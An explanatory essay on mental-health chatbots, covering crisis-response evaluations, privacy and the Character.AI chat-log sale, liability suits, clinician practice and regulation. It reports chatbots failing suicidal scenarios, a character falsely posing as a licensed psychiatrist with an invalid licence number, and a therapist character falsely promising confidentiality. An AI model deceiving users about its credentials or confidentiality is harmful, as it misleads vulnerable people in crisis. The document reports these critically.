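In the most direct test, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski put simulated suicidal scenarios to 29 chatbot agents in 2025. According to Nadkarni and colleagues, none met the strict criteria for an adequate response, 15 met the relaxed criteria for a marginal one, and 14 were inadequate. The chatbots commonly failed to provide emergency contact information or misunderstood the context. Developers can add a missing phone number fairly easily, but poor understanding of context is harder to fix.

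Another evaluation in the same guide found that chatbots matched experts on questions that carried very low or very high suicide risk but were inconsistent on those in between. This is a serious weakness because people often hint at suicidal thoughts before they state them. In another test, researchers told ChatGPT about a new mother with insomnia, mood changes and thoughts of harming her baby. It suggested better sleep habits, support, patience and a "safety assessment", but did not mention postpartum psychosis, suicide or urgent psychiatric treatment.

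Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*. They collected accounts from 180 people who had experienced suicidality or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse, turned these into written cases, and gave them to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models detected the type of risk with high accuracy, and their severity ratings largely matched the participants' own. Suicidality was harder for the models to assess than the other two risks.

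The models in that study were instructed to look for risk, whereas ChatGPT has to detect it in a conversation that may have started with something unrelated, such as a cover letter. An earlier study by some of the same researchers comes closer to this situation. Their therapy-oriented chatbot, Amanda, detected risk in only a minority of the cases that a human reader flagged. The team later added a second AI program to monitor for danger and a third to run a structured assessment, and the system then completed full assessments most of the time in simulated conversations. Separate monitoring therefore looks promising, although these simulations did not test it with people in actual danger.

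All of this evidence is old by the standards of the technology. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet and may handle a crisis much better. Vowels and colleagues name two recent benchmarks, MindBench and VeraMH, that researchers built to assess safety in mental health conversations. Current models' results on these benchmarks would be better evidence about today's ChatGPT than the 2025 failures are.

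Vowels and colleagues note that human clinicians also predict suicide only modestly well, even when they use structured professional judgement. But a worried clinician can ask more questions, call a relative or arrange a hospital bed. People in crisis in the United States can also turn to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline instead of a chatbot, even if they have no therapist. Its trained counsellors answer day and night by phone, text or online chat.

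## Privacy, accountability and what King asks of clinicians and regulators

In a June 2023 article, King gave psychiatrists three reasons not to use ChatGPT in their practice yet: the quality of the text behind its answers, OpenAI's handling of conversations, and the difficulty of saying who is accountable for an error. All three also apply to some extent to patients looking for support. The first is the most outdated. The other two are probably more serious for a patient at home than for a doctor.

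### The text behind the answers

King wrote in PsychiatryOnline that 84% of ChatGPT's training text came from webpages, ranging from Wikipedia to Reddit and spam, and 16% from books and news articles. She worried about accuracy and about bias, which can grow as developers turn the text into a working model. As a workaround, she suggested giving ChatGPT an excerpt from a reliable text and asking for a summary.

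She also described ChatGPT as a way of packaging internet information from before 2021. That is no longer true, since ChatGPT can search the web and OpenAI has replaced the underlying model several times. Another 2023 article, *Harnessing AI for Psychiatric Use Requires More Nuanced Discussion* in Psychiatric News, criticized most doctors writing for or against these tools for ignoring the differences between versions. King's article doesn't name a version either.

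Part of the objection still holds. A patient who asks a chatbot about stopping an antidepressant may not know whether the answer reflects prescribing guidance or a stranger's forum post. Web search helps if the patient opens the links and can judge them. King's workaround is less useful to patients, because most don't have a psychiatry textbook to paste from.

### Chat logs and clinical records

In 2023, King reported that OpenAI collected all conversation history and trained its models on it unless users opted out. The company could also share personal identifiers and location data with vendors, law enforcement and parties to business transactions. She concluded that doctors should not enter patient information. These were the terms in June 2023, so patients deciding what to type today should check the current policy and settings.

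In April 2026, HCPLive paraphrased King as saying that patients may not recognise that AI platforms are not confidential. HIPAA applies mainly to clinicians, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It therefore protects a remark about suicidal thoughts in King's notes, but not the same remark in the patient's own ChatGPT account. If the patient sends King a transcript through the hospital's messaging system, HIPAA protects the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's. A court can order a clinician to disclose records, but clinicians have a legal duty of confidentiality that chatbot companies generally lack.

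The American Psychiatric Association has taken the same view. In *Patient-Provider Considerations*, a presentation for the association to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Trainum (2025) warned that people were confiding in "non-confidential chatbots".

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and set out to sell its assets. State attorneys general said the assets included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to children (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026). Some users had disclosed mental health problems in those chats. A character posing as a therapist had assured testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026).

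Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already permitted a transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous", Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reported. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale, and North Carolina's said the court had ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review it. On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the successful bidder for the platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The deal covers user accounts, and a court hearing was still to come in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

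When a medical practice is sold, HIPAA allows its records to go only to a buyer that HIPAA will also cover. King has not commented on the Character.AI sale, but the OpenAI policy she criticised in 2023 also allowed disclosure in business transactions, so the risk is not limited to companion apps.

### Accountability for errors

King's third objection was that a company can dismiss a mistake as within the system's margin of error, even though that margin partly reflects decisions people made while building it. Companies also disclose little about their data and training methods, which makes it harder to trace an error to a decision.

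The objection is stronger for a patient alone at home than in the setting King was writing about, because no doctor remains responsible for that patient's care.

*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, reports that as of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died, came closest with a suit against Character.AI's maker, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. That distinction could matter a great deal for claims about bad advice, which is harder to describe as a defect than a missing age check.

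The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a finding on whether the app caused the death. Florida and at least six other states have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, but no court had ruled on those suits by late October. King's 2023 complaint therefore remains largely valid.

### Asking patients about AI

King advises clinicians to ask about AI use when taking a patient's routine medical history. She wants to know how often patients use these tools and for what, partly because the answers can reveal reliance. The March 2026 HCPLive feature adds that clinicians should ask without judgement, attributing this advice to "experts" in general.

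Patients can benefit from consulting a chatbot in front of their doctor, as the patient who asked ChatGPT about a medication in front of King did. King did not say which drug it was or what ChatGPT answered, but a doctor who sees the question can notice what the patient left out. Someone asking about lithium, for instance, might not mention that she hopes to become pregnant, which could change the advice. If she asked at home, she might just stop taking the drug.

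King usually goes through patients' printouts with them. This seems worthwhile for a few pages, but nobody can read two years of conversations in one appointment. The patient will have to choose excerpts, and may choose ones that support a view they already hold.

In *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026), Saba and Weeks make much the same recommendation. In a passage quoted in InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*, they write that professional guidance concentrates on how clinicians should use AI and pays less attention to conversations about patients' use. King's writing from 2023 also concentrated on clinicians' use. Saba told Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) that they were not calling AI use good or bad, just as they wouldn't call "consulting with a friend" good or bad. King used the same comparison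 as a warning, but a clinician who shares her doubts can still ask patients about their AI use in a neutral way.

The answers may be useful even when the chatbot's advice was harmless. In *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (Chatterjee, 2026), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association gives the example of someone who takes marital problems to a chatbot to avoid a difficult conversation with their spouse. Tom Insel adds that people tell chatbots things they are afraid to tell anyone else, including thoughts of suicide.

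In KevinMD, the psychiatrist Muhamad Aly Rifai proposes asking every new patient whether they use chatbots for therapy, companionship, medication advice, crisis support, relationship advice or reassurance. This more specific question is probably better than "Do you use AI?", since a patient who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce may not think of it as a health matter.

Saba and Weeks's article is a two-page argument rather than a trial, and King offers no data on whether asking improves patients' health. The case for asking is that a question takes a minute and the potential benefit is large.

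The subject already seems to come up often, since 77% of psychologists in the American Psychological Association survey had patients who were using AI. However, the 1,242 psychologists who responded in April 2026 were only 6.3% of those invited, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

More than a third of the psychologists whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship had seen some dependency, and 15% reported delusional thinking associated with it, according to Scientific American. But epocrates reports that 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. That is a good reason for clinicians to start with an open question, because a patient who hears a warning first may never mention practising breathing exercises with ChatGPT. The association's guide for patients advises them to take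 what they learn to a licensed professional and to be sceptical of a chatbot that suggests pulling away from real relationships.

### Evidence and the app evaluation framework

King wants evidence that these products are safe, but she has not described the studies that would supply it. Her earlier work on apps gives a better idea of how she might judge a particular product.

UT Southwestern lists her as the third of 16 authors on a 2021 paper that updated the American Psychiatric Association's framework for evaluating mental health apps. John Torous was the last author. The framework has five steps:

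1. Access and background: who made the app, what it costs and which devices it runs on.
2. Privacy and security: what data the app collects, who receives them and whether the user can delete them.
3. Clinical foundation: whether there is evidence that the app does what its developer claims.
4. Usability: whether this particular patient will find it easy to use.
5. Therapeutic goal: whether it fits the patient's treatment and lets them share information with the clinician.

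ChatGPT does well on the first and fourth steps, which helps explain its popularity. It does much worse on privacy, and there is little evidence for its clinical foundation because most trials tested other chatbots. King's patients have improvised on the last step by printing out their conversations.

The framework predates ChatGPT and suits apps with fixed content better than chatbots. A clinician can review a set of breathing exercises in ten minutes and know roughly what the patient will see, but the same time spent with ChatGPT reveals much less because its answers depend on what the user types and which model OpenAI is running at the time.

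### Regulation and the Pennsylvania suit

King wrote in 2023 that regulation may improve transparency, accuracy, accountability and privacy, and in 2026 she again called for regulatory frameworks. She named no law or agency in either place, so it would be wrong to credit her with the more detailed proposals of the organisations she belongs to. Trainum's presentation, for example, recommended a standard "AI facts label", mandatory clinical involvement in high-risk uses, and monitoring of products after release.

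Whether the FDA reviews a chatbot depends largely on what its developer says it is for. The agency regulates software intended to diagnose or treat an illness as a medical device, but generally does not regulate general wellness products. A company can therefore avoid review by not claiming to treat anything, even if many of its users want treatment. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, calls this a "gray zone" in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*. He wants Congress to require FDA review for any chatbot that crosses into diagnosis or treatment.

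States have moved faster. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) prohibits companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. California's SB 243 (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Chatbot safety laws in several more states are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026).

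Pennsylvania relied on a much older kind of rule when it sued Character.AI on May 1, 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it he felt sad, empty and tired, and it mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It then gave a licence number that the state says is invalid. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

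The state alleges unlicensed practice of medicine and wants a court order to stop it. Under the statute, the state does not have to show that anyone was injured, which is a considerable advantage because it is hard to prove that a chatbot made a particular person ill. But the suit is about a false claim to be a doctor, so it might well not affect a general chatbot that gave the same advice without claiming a licence.

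Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states want any buyer of the bankrupt Character.AI to remove characters that present themselves as therapists or doctors and to add crisis safeguards. They also want users to be able to delete their data before a sale.

### The cost of strict rules

Strict rules could take chatbots away from people who have no other help. Rifai, who supports firm limits on chatbots, concedes that AI did not create the shortage of care and that some patients use it because no human was available. In Pierce's *Use of AI Chatbots Grows in Mental Health Care; Physicians Can Help*, the Austin psychiatrist Thomas Kim similarly attributes chatbot use to cost, distance and long waiting lists.

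This objection is more serious for some rules than for others. A ban on fake medical licences does users almost no harm, and neither does a requirement to delete chats on request or show a crisis number. Whyte goes further and proposes that chatbots should not even suggest a condition such as anxiety or depression. An uninsured person who describes months of dread and poor sleep would then get no hint that they may have a treatable illness, and might never look for treatment.

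Regulation may also fall on the wrong products. A company that tests a therapy chatbot and markets it as treatment faces FDA review, and in Illinois it may be unable to offer the product without a licensed professional. ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as treatment, remains available. If the specialised products disappear, people without a therapist will probably use ChatGPT, which has less evidence behind it.

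King has not discussed this trade-off for patients, beyond her general wish in 2023 for a balance between innovation and regulation.
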